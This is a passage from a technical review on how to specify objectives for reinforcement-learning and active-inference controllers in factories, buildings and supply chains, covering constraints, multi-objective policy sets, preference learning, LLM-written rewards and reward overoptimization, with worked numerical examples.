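Luo and colleagues chose this design because they "found it very hard to elicit specific penalty values" for small, acceptable violations, and because they couldn't guarantee a hard limit. A controller can always keep its own commands within a range, but water temperature an hour from now also depends on the weather and on demand. An emissions cap likewise limits an outcome that the controller doesn't fully determine. BCOOLER stayed within its limits only as far as its predictions were right, and engineers sometimes adjusted it by hand.

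BCOOLER's energy goal was based on average energy use over a fixed period ahead, with no discount factor, because facility managers found this easier to understand. The limits could use a different period, since temperatures and energy use respond at different speeds.

BCOOLER and Trane's existing rules controlled each site on alternate days, so that both ran in similar weather. BCOOLER cut energy use by about 9% on the campus and 13% in the mixed-use building. These trials are much stronger evidence than a simulation, but they took the buildings' demand for cooling as given, so they did not test how much output to give up to save energy.

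Newer trials are smaller or less complete. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, tested both methods in an occupied house. Compared with a constant temperature setting, MPC saved 18.1% of the heat pump's energy (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 30.9%) and RL saved 20.9% (2.6 to 38.3%). The intervals overlap so much that the trial doesn't show which method is better. Mulayim and colleagues estimate that RL would take about a third less engineering effort in another house, but they had trouble starting the learned controller safely.

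The hotel system that Ali and colleagues describe combines fixed limits with a weighted reward. A valve may move by at most 10 percentage points every five minutes, whatever the learned policy recommends, and training can't alter that rule. The reward still trades off comfort against energy, with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 respectively. The system has run only in shadow mode, so nobody knows yet how well the combination works.

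### A menu of policies

People who can't choose a limit in advance may find it easier to choose from actual results. *Multi-objective* RL uses a separate reward for each goal and produces a set of policies along the frontier.

*Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Objective Multi-Echelon Supply Chain Optimisation* (Rachman, Tingey and colleagues, 2025) applied this to simulated supply chains with suppliers, factories, warehouses and shops. Each day the controller decided how much to make and ship, which required 59 decisions in the largest network. The three goals were high profit, low greenhouse gas emissions and equal service, meaning every market should receive a similar share of what it ordered.

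The study compared three ways to produce a set of options to choose from. The first trained a separate policy for each of 21 fixed sets of weights. The second trained several policies together, let them share experience in some versions, and kept every policy that no other policy beat on all goals. The third was an evolutionary search that repeatedly combined and altered complete production plans.

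| Method | Policies on the menu | Time to produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate training with fixed weights | 21 | 3.5 to 6.3 hours |
| Joint training | 30 to 70 | 1.4 to 1.9 hours |
| Evolutionary search | 50 to 130 | 10 to 47 minutes |

The evolutionary search was fast, but its plans for the largest network were poor and nearly identical. Separate training produced some of the best individual policies, and some jointly trained policies were worse on every goal. But separate training left large gaps between policies, while joint training covered the range much more evenly. A manager who wants to see how another 5% cut in emissions would affect production needs closely spaced policies, so joint training is more useful for exploring the trade-off. After the manager finds a promising region, engineers could train a few policies there separately.

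In all three networks, higher profit came with higher emissions. None of the three goals directly penalised unmet demand. Rachman and colleagues note that a controller could therefore reduce emissions by producing less, and the separately trained policies did keep production low and lost the most sales in the two smaller networks. Even the equality goal doesn't prevent this, because a supply chain that delivers nothing serves every market equally. Such a policy would also have almost no emissions, so it would belong on the frontier. Even if the algorithm doesn't optimise unfilled orders, a menu for managers should show them next to profit and emissions.

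The frontier changes when a supplier closes or a new machine arrives, and the menu of policies then needs updating. *MIRACL* (Rachman, Tingey and colleagues, 2026) presents a method intended to make this faster. The method first trains on many randomly generated supply chains to find a starting policy that adapts quickly, then trains on the real task for 5,000 to 20,000 steps instead of about 500,000. For the smallest network, this cut the time from 84 minutes to 14, after 8 minutes of shared initial training, and covered about 10% more of the range of good outcomes than joint training. For the largest network, the time fell only from 111 minutes to 77, and coverage was about 20% lower, although with ten runs per method the difference in coverage could be due to chance.

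### One controller with an adjustable setting

A plant can also use a single policy that takes the weights as an input, which the operator can adjust. *Learning Control Policies for Variable Objectives from Offline Data* (Weber, Swazinna and colleagues, 2023) describes one developed at Siemens. Its example is a gas turbine whose operator wants maximum power when demand is high, and low fuel use, wear or emissions at other times. The method learns a model of the plant from recorded data, then trains the policy on that model with randomly chosen weights, so that training covers the full range of weights.

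Weber and colleagues tested the method on a simulated industrial process in which reducing equipment fatigue required higher consumption. At one standard setting, the policy did as well as published controllers trained only for that setting. But the recorded data came from 200,000 steps of random actions, which few plant owners would allow on a real turbine.

An adjustable controller is useful only if giving a goal more weight improves the results for that goal. De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, using three computer games with three goals each. They ran each controller at 30 combinations of weights and calculated the rank correlation between the weight on a goal and the reward earned for it. A value of 1 means that raising the weight always raises the reward, 0 means no consistent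 relationship, and a negative value means that the reward tends to fall as the weight rises.

| Game | Rank correlation for each goal |
|---|---|
| Tetris | 0.87, 0.73, 0.70 |
| A multiplayer battle game | 0.74, 0.52, 0.06 |
| Snake | 0.96, −0.16, −0.66 |

The Tetris controller followed its settings fairly well. In the battle game, one of the three weights had almost no effect, and in Snake, raising the weight on one goal clearly lowered the reward for that goal. The usual measures of multi-objective performance did not reveal these faults. Ordinary controllers that ignored the weights scored higher than the adjustable controller on the most common measure in both the battle game and Snake.

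These are games, and nobody seems to have published the same test for a factory. But engineers could easily run it on a simulator by moving the emissions dial from one end to the other and checking that emissions fall at each step. Without this test, an operator could turn the dial towards low emissions during a pollution alert and see no change, or even an increase. A set of separate policies is safer in this respect because engineers can measure each policy before installing it.

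### What people still have to specify

Using limits or a set of policies does not correct a bad measurement. In the earlier heating example, where the reward omitted emissions from gas, a tight cap on counted CO2 would push the controller towards the gas boiler, just as the reward did. With a set of policies, each would have to supply the same heat, so the one that burns only gas would eliminate all the others because its counted emissions are zero.

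People also have to list everything that matters. BCOOLER's reward was simple because engineers had written 24 separate limits. Each limit needed a threshold, a direction and a period, and somebody had to know that the quantity it limited was important. To limit wear, for example, a plant's engineers have to count machine starts and decide how many are acceptable.

When managers choose from a set of policies, their choice depends on which results they see. In the Darmstadt simulation, the learned controller beat the old rules on cost, emissions and temperature, but it ran the heat and power units for much shorter periods. Managers who saw only the first three results would have chosen it without noticing the shorter runs.

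## Learning the objective from people and language models

A manager who picks one policy from a set shows roughly how much energy they think a lost part is worth. Several methods infer the reward from such evidence, so nobody has to choose a weight. The evidence can be comparisons between pairs of runs, operators' past decisions, or answers from a language model given a description of the task.

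### Comparing two runs

Software can tune a controller's settings automatically, but it needs an objective. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) points out that automatic tuning may therefore only move the work from adjusting the controller to adjusting the objective. Learning the objective from an operator's comparisons can avoid this problem, because an operator can often tell which of two runs went better without being able to score either.

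The usual way to learn from such answers is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

If both runs have the same reward, the operator is equally likely to pick either. If one run's reward is higher by 1, the operator picks that run 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, 95% of the time. Fitting the model means finding the reward R that makes the recorded answers as likely as possible.

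Suppose an operator of the car-parts workstation compares a normal run with one that makes ten fewer parts. If the second run saves 20 kWh, the operator prefers the normal one, so a part is worth more than 2 kWh. If it saves 50 kWh, the operator prefers the second run, so a part is worth less than 5 kWh. If the answers are perfectly reliable, the next question should use a saving of 35 kWh, which would halve the range. Five questions chosen this way would narrow it to about 0.1 kWh.

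People aren't that reliable when the options are close. Let v be the value of a part in kilowatt-hours, and suppose that a lead of 10 kWh counts as one unit of reward. The probability of the operator's first two answers is then σ(v − 2) × σ(5 − v):

| Value of a part | Probability of both answers |
|---|---|
| 1 kWh | 26% |
| 2 kWh | 48% |
| 3.5 kWh | 67% |
| 5 kWh | 48% |
| 6 kWh | 26% |

The best estimate is 3.5 kWh, but the true value could still lie outside the bracket. An operator who values a part at 4 kWh would answer the 35 kWh question correctly only 62% of the time, so engineers would have to ask it more than once.

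In the simple weighted sum, a range of 2 to 5 kWh corresponds to φ between 0.80 and 0.91. At the prices assumed earlier, with €5 of profit per part, the same range implies a carbon price between about €2,100 and €5,900 per tonne. The operator never mentioned carbon, so managers should see these figures before anyone trains a controller on the answers.

Krupa, El Hasnaouy and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the MPC objective function from human preferences*, used the same formula to learn an objective for an MPC planner. They simulated three masses joined by springs, which the planner had to bring to rest. A hidden formula that penalised movement and force picked the better run in each pair, and no people took part, despite the title. For each number of training comparisons, they fitted 20 objectives and kept the one that best predicted 500 test comparisons. They then ran the planner from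 200 random starting positions.

| Comparisons used | Test comparisons predicted correctly | Extra cost compared with the hidden formula |
|---|---|---|
| None (random objective) | 82.6% | 83.3% |
| 20 | 92.0% | 35.5% |
| 60 | 94.8% | 10.8% |
| 100 | 95.0% | 23.0% |
| 400 | 99.4% | 4.3% |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 1.3% |

A thousand comparisons were enough for nearly ideal control, but at 30 seconds each they would take an operator more than eight hours. The share of correct predictions is a poor guide to how well a controller will perform. Even a random objective predicted 83% of comparisons correctly, presumably because many pairs were easy to judge, and the controller based on 100 comparisons did worse than the one based on 60. The learned weights didn't necessarily resemble the hidden ones, even when the control was good. An engineer therefore can't determine the value of a part from a learned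 objective, and has to run the controller to see what it gives up.

### Comparisons with several goals

*Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Luan and Jia, 2025) extends preference-based learning to several goals. A "teacher" sees two stretches of operation and a set of weights for the goals, and picks the stretch that is better under those weights. The algorithm learns a separate reward for each goal from these choices and trains one policy with adjustable weights.

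In one test, Mu and colleagues simulated an energy store with two goals, to spend little on electricity and to discharge rarely so that the equipment lasts longer. Averaged over random weightings of these goals, the policy trained on comparisons scored higher than one trained directly on the true rewards. A program calculated every answer from those same rewards, so the comparisons contained no extra information. Mu and colleagues suggest that preferences guide learning more flexibly, but with only five runs, luck may also have helped. The program answered 3,000 questions in each round, far more than any group of operators could.

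For a factory, the main difficulty is that the teacher has to know the weights before answering. Asking which run is better if output counts for 70% and energy for 30% is no easier than asking for φ. Mu and colleagues also prove that comparisons on one goal at a time can identify the whole frontier, including the compromises that a weighted sum misses. But a meter can show which of two runs used less energy, so these comparisons don't need an operator.

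Few experiments have involved people who run industrial equipment. *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2025) describes one on high-moisture extrusion, a process used to make meat substitutes. Three qualified operators first judged 15 initial configurations of the machine. An algorithm then used their spoken preferences to recommend further configurations, which they also judged. This experiment is much closer to factory work than experiments with masses on springs, but every new configuration needs a physical trial.

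Operators may also have to judge a plant that is still responding to the last change. *Human-in-the-loop* (2025) presents a controller that learns from preferences without waiting for the plant to settle, and derives a limit on the resulting error. The tests were simulations of thermal comfort.

### Operators' past decisions

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward from records of what operators did, and most plants have years of these. The algorithm assumes the operators were trying, with occasional mistakes, to maximise some unknown reward, and searches for one under which their decisions score better than the alternatives. *Multi-Mode Process Control Using Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies this to industrial processes with several modes of operation. *Uncovering expert objectives in production planning via inverse optimization* (2026), an industrial case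 study, uses inverse optimisation, a closely related technique.

Many rewards can usually explain the same decisions. Suppose the records show that an operator always left all six machines on at the car-parts workstation. Loffredo's preferred policy would have saved 2.8 kWh for each lost part. If the operator knew about that policy and rejected it, they must value a part at more than 2.8 kWh, but the records fit a value of 3 kWh as well as one of 3,000. If the operator didn't know about it, the records contain no evidence about the trade-off.

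The weight an operator gives to carbon is especially hard to infer. Suppose an operator acts as if electricity cost €0.19 per kWh when the bill is €0.15. At an emission factor of 0.4 kg per kWh, the extra 4 cents could reflect a carbon price of €100 per tonne, worry about overheating, or a charge for peak demand. Records can separate these explanations only if the emission factor varies. An operator who cared about carbon would add 2 cents when the factor was 0.2 and 7 cents when it was 0.7, while one worried about overheating would add the same amount in both cases.

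Few operators have had any reason to act this way. If managers judged them on output and no screen in the control room showed emissions, their decisions won't have depended on emissions, and the algorithm will give carbon a weight near zero. That weight would describe their past decisions correctly, but the company may want a new controller because its goals have changed. A few weeks of records from operators who can see hourly emissions and are allowed to lose some output would be more useful than ten years of the old records.

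### A written reward as evidence

*Inverse reward design*, which Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues proposed in a 2017 paper of that name, starts from a reward that an engineer has already written. Engineers test a reward in certain situations and keep it if the controller behaves well there. The reward is therefore good evidence of what they want in those situations and weak evidence about any others. By Bayes' rule,

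P(true reward, given the written one) ∝ P(written reward, given the true one) × P(true reward)

The first factor on the right is large if, in the test situations, the written reward produces behaviour that also scores highly under the candidate true reward.

In the earlier heating example, the engineer left gas out of the reward. Suppose the program considers that each kilowatt-hour of heat from the gas boiler might emit 0, 0.22 or 0.5 kg of CO2. If the boiler stayed off throughout testing, the engineer would have been satisfied with the written reward whichever figure was right, so the program can't use that reward to tell which is more likely. A cautious controller then plans for the highest figure. At that rate, supplying all the heat from gas would emit 50 kg of CO2 an hour, against 15 kg from electricity, so the controller keeps using electricity and the omission of gas from the reward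 does no harm.

This caution can also prevent real improvements. On a grid with an emission factor of 0.4, switching to the boiler would cut emissions, but the controller would still not switch because gas might emit 50 kg. The method also requires gas use as an input. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested it in small artificial worlds, where a simulated robot avoided lava that its designer hadn't anticipated. A factory has many more quantities that could matter, and a controller cautious about all of them may do very little.

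### Rewards written by language models

Language models can write a reward as code. In Eureka, a system from 2023, the model reads the simulator's code and writes several rewards. Eureka trains a policy on each one and returns the results to the model, which revises the best reward. The user has to supply a measure of success.

Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, tried to remove that requirement. Their system, LEARN-Opt, starts from a written description of the machine and the task. A language model writes the rewards and also the measures for judging them, and three separately written judging programs vote on the best candidate. Cardenoso and Caarls ran the whole process ten times on each of five simulated robot and control tasks, then tested the ten resulting rewards with new random starting points:

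| Task and measure | Original reward | LEARN-Opt, average of ten | LEARN-Opt, best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole (error, lower is better) | 0.0048 | 0.0056 | 0.0034 |
| Hovering (distance from target, lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| Four-legged running (speed, higher is better) | 7.04 | 5.30 | 8.07 |
| Humanoid running (speed, higher is better) | 5.79 | 4.46 | 5.42 |
| Opening a drawer (share of time open, higher is better) | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.52 |

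The average reward did worse than the original on every task, while the best of ten did better on four of the five. Cardenoso and Caarls conclude that users should run the system several times. But they identified the best of the ten using measures they had written themselves, so the process still needed a human measure of success at the last step. Giving LEARN-Opt those measures from the start raised the four-legged robot's average speed from 5.30 to 7.01.

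In *RF-Agent*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) organised the search for rewards as a tree, so that the language model can return to earlier ideas and combine them. They tested the method on 17 simulated robot tasks, none of them industrial. On the seven simpler tasks, it tried up to 80 rewards per task, and with GPT-4o its rewards beat those written by human experts on all seven. For example, the four-legged robot ran at 7.10, compared with 6.75 under the experts' reward.

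These tasks came with a score for the search to maximise, such as speed. The language model had to turn that score into a reward that a policy could learn from. The difficulty is real, since robots trained directly on the score did badly (the four-legged one reached a speed of only 0.14). But a factory whose managers can't decide between output and emissions has no such score. Both studies used models that are now well behind the best available. Newer ones would probably write better code, but someone would still have to decide how much a lost part is worth.

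Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process*, use a language model to choose the terms of a reward but an optimisation program to set their weights, because language models were poor at numerical tuning. They tested this on 35 simulated tasks, again with a given measure of performance. In a factory, a language model given the maintenance manuals might suggest a term for machine starts, which Loffredo's reward lacked, and an engineer could then decide how heavily to penalise each start.

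Bahrpeyma and Reichelt (2026) review manufacturing control in *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation*. They consider language models promising for drafting rewards, but find no evidence yet that they can replace trained policies where control has to be fast and safe. A language model that only helps write the reward causes no delay in the factory, because the finished controller runs without it. Tests on physical equipment are rare. In one of the few that Bahrpeyma and Reichelt describe, a language model was used to write a reward for a team of robots that assemble into shapes.

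### A language model as the judge

A language model can also compare runs in place of the operator. Zhao, Cahill and Dusparic (2026), in *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control with Reinforcement Learning*, tried this on a problem similar to a factory's. They simulated a road junction whose traffic lights should let many cars through while keeping CO2 emissions low. Before training, they instructed GPT-4.1 nano to "improve environmental impact while preserving or only marginally reducing throughput". They then gave it descriptions of two stretches of traffic, including the number of cars and the grams of carbon emitted, and it selected the better one or indicated that it was unsure.

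The resulting controller emitted about 65 grams of CO2 per second. A controller with a weighted reward emitted about 60, with similar throughput, but Zhao and colleagues had to try nine weights to find it. The language model made about 20,000 comparisons per run, of which they discarded the 44% that were inconclusive. They estimated that each run cost 10 to 20 US cents and used one to two million tokens (the word fragments that language models process). That allows only 50 to 100 tokens per comparison, too few for two descriptions of the traffic, so the real cost was probably higher, though still small.

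In a second test, the wording of the instructions strongly affected the result. When both directions had equal priority, traffic split about evenly. When the instructions gave priority to north–south traffic because of buses, that direction's share rose to 58%. When they asked for high north–south throughput because of possible emergency vehicles, it rose to 77%. The instructions therefore act as a weight, but nobody can calculate in advance what weight a word like "marginally" stands for. An engineer could find out by giving the model the same questions as the workstation operator, with savings of 20, 35 and 50 kWh for ten lost parts.

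### What the judge doesn't see

People and language models can judge only what someone shows them. In the heating example, an operator who sees only the room temperature and the electricity meter will prefer the run that burns gas. Short recordings cause a similar problem. Over one hour, a heating network looks best if it empties its storage tank, because it doesn't have to refill the tank until later.

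One response is to choose the questions carefully, which researchers call *active learning*. Zhao and colleagues trained three reward models at once. Before each round of questions, they drew 5,120 random pairs and kept the 1,024 on which the three models disagreed most. This avoids asking about obvious cases, but it may also explain why the language model was so often unsure.

Active learning can find a disagreement only if the models have the relevant information. If none of them receives gas readings, they may all agree that the boiler is clean, and the operator will never get a question about it. Engineers therefore have to show whoever makes the comparisons the same measures they would log for an audit, from runs long enough to include delayed effects.

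### Whose preferences count

Operators, managers and the public may want different things. Suppose nine operators value a part at 5 kWh and one environmental manager values it at 2 kWh. If engineers ask them whether to give up ten parts to save 35 kWh, the operators say no and the manager says yes. A single Bradley–Terry model fitted to all their answers treats the manager's answer as a mistake, and its estimate of a part's value depends on how many operators and managers the engineers happened to ask.

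Mu and colleagues suggest treating such disagreements as different weights on the same goals, so that their adjustable policy can serve people with different priorities. But a factory can run at only one setting at a time, so someone still has to decide whose priorities to use, which is the same decision as setting the carbon price.

Engineers would do better to ask people only about what they know. Operators can judge whether a restart is worth the wear on a machine or whether a late order will cause trouble further down the line. Engineers can learn these trade-offs from operators' comparisons and add emissions at the carbon price managers have approved. This fits Roy's (2024) conclusion in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that no single method suits every application.

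### When a controller optimises a learned reward

A learned reward is still a proxy, and its errors do more harm as the optimiser searches more policies. Suppose many policies are equally good, but the learned reward misjudges each by a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 10 policies will then look about 1.5 better than it is, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 about 3.2 better.

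Krupa and colleagues' second experiment shows how this can happen in control. Under the new hidden rule, the run in which the masses settled sooner ranked higher, and ties went to the run with the smaller peak force. After 20 comparisons, the learned objective predicted 90.6% of test answers about other controllers' runs, against 83.2% for a random objective. Yet the controller that optimised it took a median of 16 steps to settle the masses, against 10 with random objectives.

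With 1,000 comparisons, the median settling time fell to 8 steps, but the average peak force rose from 0.52 to 2.38. When the rule ignored force altogether, the masses settled in 5 steps and the force reached 6.38. Krupa and colleagues had removed the limit on force for this test, so nothing else limited it. The equivalent in a factory might be motor wear that the operators' comparisons never covered.

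Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the same effect in language models, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A large reward model stood in for people, and smaller ones learned from its answers. As optimisation against a learned reward continued, the true score rose and then fell. When the method was simply to pick the best of many answers, the true gain followed

gain = d × (α − βd)

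where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the original model's usual ones, and α and β are constants fitted to the results. The gain peaks at d = α ÷ 2β and then declines. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but a factory would have to measure its own curve.

An engineer can account for uncertainty by training several reward models and subtracting a penalty from the reward where they disagree, much as BCOOLER did with its predictions of energy use and temperature. The penalty discourages the controller from moving into conditions that the comparisons never covered, but it fails if all the models make the same mistake.

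Another precaution is to keep asking questions during training. Zhao et al. and Mu et al. both collected new comparisons as the policy changed, then used the updated reward model to rescore the stored data. If the controller starts to exploit an error, the judge soon sees runs that show the new behaviour. In a factory, operators therefore have to stay available throughout training. Before installing the controller, engineers should also ask operators who supplied none of the training answers to compare its runs with the old controller's.

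## Active inference: stating preferred outcomes instead of rewards

Methods that use comparisons, operators' records or language models all produce a reward for a controller to maximise. *Active inference* is supposed to work without one. Karl Friston and others developed it in neuroscience as a theory of how brains perceive and act. An active inference agent learns a model that predicts what its sensors will show, then chooses actions that make preferred observations likely and reduce its own uncertainty. According to *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026), active inference needs no explicit reward function because the preferred outcomes are part of the model. If that works in a factory, a manager could describe a good shift instead of deciding how many kilowatt-hours a lost part is worth.

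### Two kinds of free energy

An agent rarely sees everything that matters. A workstation's sensors may show how full the buffer is but not how worn each machine is. The agent therefore keeps a belief Q(s), which gives a probability to each possible hidden state s. Its model P(o, s) gives the probability that state s and observation o occur together. *Variational free energy* measures how badly the model and the belief fit what the sensors actually showed:

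F = average over Q of [log Q(s) − log P(o, s)]

F is never lower than −log P(o), the *surprise* of the observation. An observation with a 90% probability under the model has a surprise of 0.1, and one with a 1% probability has a surprise of 4.6. F equals the surprise only when the belief Q is exactly what Bayes' rule gives. Lowering F therefore improves the model's predictions and the agent's beliefs together.

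Planning is about observations that haven't happened yet, so the agent uses a different quantity, the *expected free energy* of a policy:

G = expected surprise under the preferences − expected information about the hidden state − expected information about the model

The designer writes the preferences as a second probability distribution, which gives high probability to the observations people want. Expected surprise is low if the policy will probably lead to those observations. Information about the hidden state is how much the agent expects the coming observations to change its beliefs about, say, which machine is worn. Information about the model is how much the agent expects to learn from them about how the plant responds, such as how long a restart takes. Both kinds of information lower G, and lower G is better, so an agent may try something just to learn from it.

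Suppose a machine has a known setting that finishes 80% of orders on time. It also has an untried setting that finishes either all orders on time or none, with equal probability. The designer's preferences give an on-time order a probability of either 0.9 or 0.99. For an agent that plans one order ahead:

| Preference for on-time orders | Setting | Expected surprise | Information | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
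| 0.9 | Known | 0.54 | 0 | 0.54 |
| 0.9 | Untried | 1.20 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| 0.99 | Known | 0.93 | 0 | 0.93 |
| 0.99 | Untried | 2.31 | 0.69 | 1.61 |

The agent tries the new setting with the milder preference but not with the stronger one. A planner that maximised the number of on-time orders would try it whenever more than four orders remain, however much the company dislikes late ones, because one trial reveals which kind of setting it is. The information term is a rough substitute for the future value of knowing something, and how well it works depends on how strongly the designer states the preferences.

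### An agent for the six machines

Taheri Yeganeh and colleagues built their first agent for the car-parts workstation in 2024. It predicted the result of repeating one action for 90 steps, because a single step changes too little to tell good actions from bad ones. To look further ahead, they added a network trained by Q-learning, an RL method, so the agent still had a reward in the ordinary sense. In the runs with the least help from that network, the agent did well mainly because of the term for information about the hidden state, while the preference term hardly distinguished between actions. The agent could also lose control of the workstation if training went on too long.

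The 2025 agent does not use Q-learning. It observes the buffer level, the state of each machine, and scores for output and energy use over the previous eight hours. The scores need a long window because parts arrive at random, so a few minutes of data are a poor measure of efficiency.

In each round of training, a policy network first runs the simulated workstation for 300 steps, where a step is any change in the state of a machine or the buffer. The program stores what the agent observed at the start and at the end, along with a summary of the policy. It then trains the model to predict the later observation directly from the earlier one and the policy, without predicting the steps in between, by lowering F on a sample of stored cases. Finally, the program holds the model fixed, calculates G for the predicted observation, and adjusts the policy network's weights slightly to lower G. The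 agent doesn't need to search through possible sequences of actions, and it keeps making these small policy updates every 300 steps after training.

A prediction of 300 steps reaches at most 50 minutes ahead, because arrivals and finished parts alone make about 360 events an hour. The predicted score covers eight hours, so more than seven of them have already happened and no policy can change them. This doesn't alter which policy looks best, but it makes the differences between policies small compared with the model's errors. Taheri Yeganeh and colleagues also tried longer predictions, up to 1,000 steps, and the agent still learned to save energy.

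### More energy saved, more parts lost

Over a simulated month, the agent used 12.49% less energy and produced 2.59% less output than leaving every machine on would have. It did better on both measures than the two DQN policies that saved the most energy, which were trained at φ = 0.93 and 0.94. The other five DQN policies saved less energy than the agent but lost at most 1.27% of the output.

The paper calls the agent's loss of output "negligible". The agent makes about 4.7 fewer parts an hour and saves 9.7 kWh, or 2.1 kWh per lost part. At the prices assumed earlier, with €5 of profit per part, the saving would offset the lost profit only if carbon cost about €5,600 per tonne. Compared with the DQN policy trained at 0.97, the agent saves only 1.5 kWh for each additional part it loses, so the carbon price would have to be about €8,000 per tonne.

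The agent looks much better if the workstation can make up lost parts later. It uses 10.2% less energy per part than keeping everything on, while the best of the seven DQN policies saves about 6.8%. Even with active inference, then, the best controller still depends on what a lost part costs.

The DQN figures come from an earlier paper by Loffredo and colleagues, so the two methods weren't trained and tested side by side. Taheri Yeganeh and colleagues selected the agent that scored best in validation and ran it in ten simulated workstations. The small margins of error (0.04 points for energy and 0.16 for output) therefore describe one trained agent, and training another might give a different result. Nobody appears to have repeated the test or tried the agent on real machines.

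### The score inside the preferences

The 2025 paper presents the agent as working "without handcrafted rewards". But the agent needs some way to tell which observations it should prefer, and its designers wrote a formula for that:

score = output × σ(c × energy score)

Output and the energy score are the two fractions from the earlier weighted sum, and σ is the function from the Bradley–Terry model, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant c sets how sensitive the score is to energy. The agent receives the combined score as one of its observations, and a higher predicted score means a lower expected surprise. The output, energy and combined scores account for four-sevenths of the model's prediction error during training, more than the buffer and all the machines together. The paper describes the combined score as analogous to a reward function.

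This formula for combining the two goals has an advantage over the weighted sum. A workstation with every machine off has zero output, so it scores zero whatever c is, which closes the loophole that Loffredo's energy-only agents found.

However, c now does the job that φ did. Leaving everything on gives an energy score of 0.133. The agent's final policy has an energy score of 0.242 and an output of 0.974. It therefore beats leaving everything on only if

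0.974 × σ(0.242c) > σ(0.133c)

which is true for c between about 0.5 and 27. Below that range, energy has too little effect on the score to make up for the lost parts. Above it, σ is already so close to one that saving more energy adds almost nothing. The paper gives no value for c.

The formula also implies an exchange rate between parts and electricity, and this rate changes as the workstation saves energy:

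| c | Worth of one part with everything on | Worth of one part under the agent's final policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.1 kWh | 2.2 kWh |
| 1 | 1.1 kWh | 1.2 kWh |
| 5 | 0.3 kWh | 0.4 kWh |
| 10 | 0.2 kWh | 0.6 kWh |
| 20 | 0.4 kWh | 3.2 kWh |
| 30 | 0.9 kWh | 24 kWh |

Above a certain point, a designer who raised c to save more energy would save less. This makes c harder to interpret than φ, which at least implies one fixed exchange rate. A company may sometimes want a rate that rises with the saving, because the controller would then cut obvious waste readily but give up fewer parts for further savings. In that case, the company should decide where the change happens.

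The choice of formula matters. The 2024 agent's preferences used the weighted sum with φ = 0.97, under which leaving everything on scores 0.974 and the 2025 agent's policy scores 0.952. Taheri Yeganeh and colleagues changed the formula because the weighted sum gave high scores for output alone, even when the controller saved hardly any energy. Their reason is sensible, but changing a formula because it scores the wrong behaviour highly is still reward design.

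Replacing energy with carbon dioxide would make c even harder to choose. Suppose the designer divides emissions by 63 kg an hour, the amount caused by drawing 90 kW from a grid that emits 0.7 kg per kWh, and sets c to 10. With everything on, one part is then worth 0.17 kg of CO2. If the grid's factor falls to 0.2, emissions drop, σ moves close to one, and a part becomes worth about 65 kg. The controller would therefore give emissions almost no weight whenever the grid was clean, although a kilogram of CO2 does the same harm at any hour.

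### Targets instead of maximums

Taheri Yeganeh and colleagues argue that a preference is more like a *setpoint*, the target value that a thermostat or PID controller is set to maintain, than a reward that accumulates. Engineers already work with setpoints, and a target can be safer than a quantity to minimise.

In the earlier heating example, the controller cut the waste and then switched to the gas boiler, whose emissions the reward left out. If the designer had instead set a target of 15 kg an hour for counted emissions, the controller would have stopped once the waste was gone, because burning gas would have moved counted emissions below 15 kg and so away from the target. But this works only if the designer knows what the plant can achieve. With a target of 10 kg, the controller would supply a third of the heat from gas, and real emissions would rise from 15 kg to about 17 kg.

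Specifying targets also involves weighting them against each other. Suppose a designer states the preferences as bell curves, with output centred on 180 parts an hour with a standard deviation of 2, and power centred on 65 kW with a standard deviation of 5. Missing either target by one standard deviation adds the same surprise, so falling short by two parts an hour is as bad as using 5 kW too much. Doubling the standard deviation for power to 10 kW would cut the penalty for the same excess to a quarter. A designer who thinks of the standard deviations as mere tolerances will set the trade-off between output and power without noticing, just as an engineer can when choosing φ.

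The workstation agent doesn't have a target in this sense. Its score keeps rising as output rises and energy falls, so the agent has no protection against going too far.

### When preferences and rewards are the same

Mathematically, it is easy to turn a reward into a preference. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, define the preferred probability of a state s from its reward R(s):

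C(s) ∝ exp(β × R(s))

The logarithm of C is then βR(s) plus a constant, so making preferred states likely means collecting reward. Conversely, the logarithm of any preference distribution can serve as a reward. For the workstation agent, the logarithm turns the product back into a sum, and the reward is log(output) + log σ(c × energy score).

The number β sets how strongly the agent prefers high rewards. Da Costa and colleagues studied what happens as β grows without limit, assuming the agent already knows how its surroundings behave and infers hidden states exactly. Standard active inference is then guaranteed to choose the reward-maximising action only when it plans one step ahead. It compares fixed sequences of actions, so it can't consider a plan such as "switch this machine off, and switch it on again if the buffer fills up". A recursive version, *sophisticated inference*, works out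 the best later action for each situation that might arise, and it maximises reward over any finite number of steps.

The 2025 workstation agent evaluates a policy that reacts to events, so it avoids the problem with fixed sequences. But the proof doesn't cover this agent, because the agent's model is learned and approximate.

Where the two approaches provably agree, the preferences are a reward in another form. Active inference still differs in its information terms, which depend on the agent's beliefs rather than the plant's state, so no ordinary reward over states can reproduce them. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, compares an agent that minimises expected free energy with the best reward-maximising policy under uncertainty. That policy already gathers information whenever doing so should increase later reward. Wei concludes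 that active inference approximates this policy by rewarding the agent directly for gaining information.

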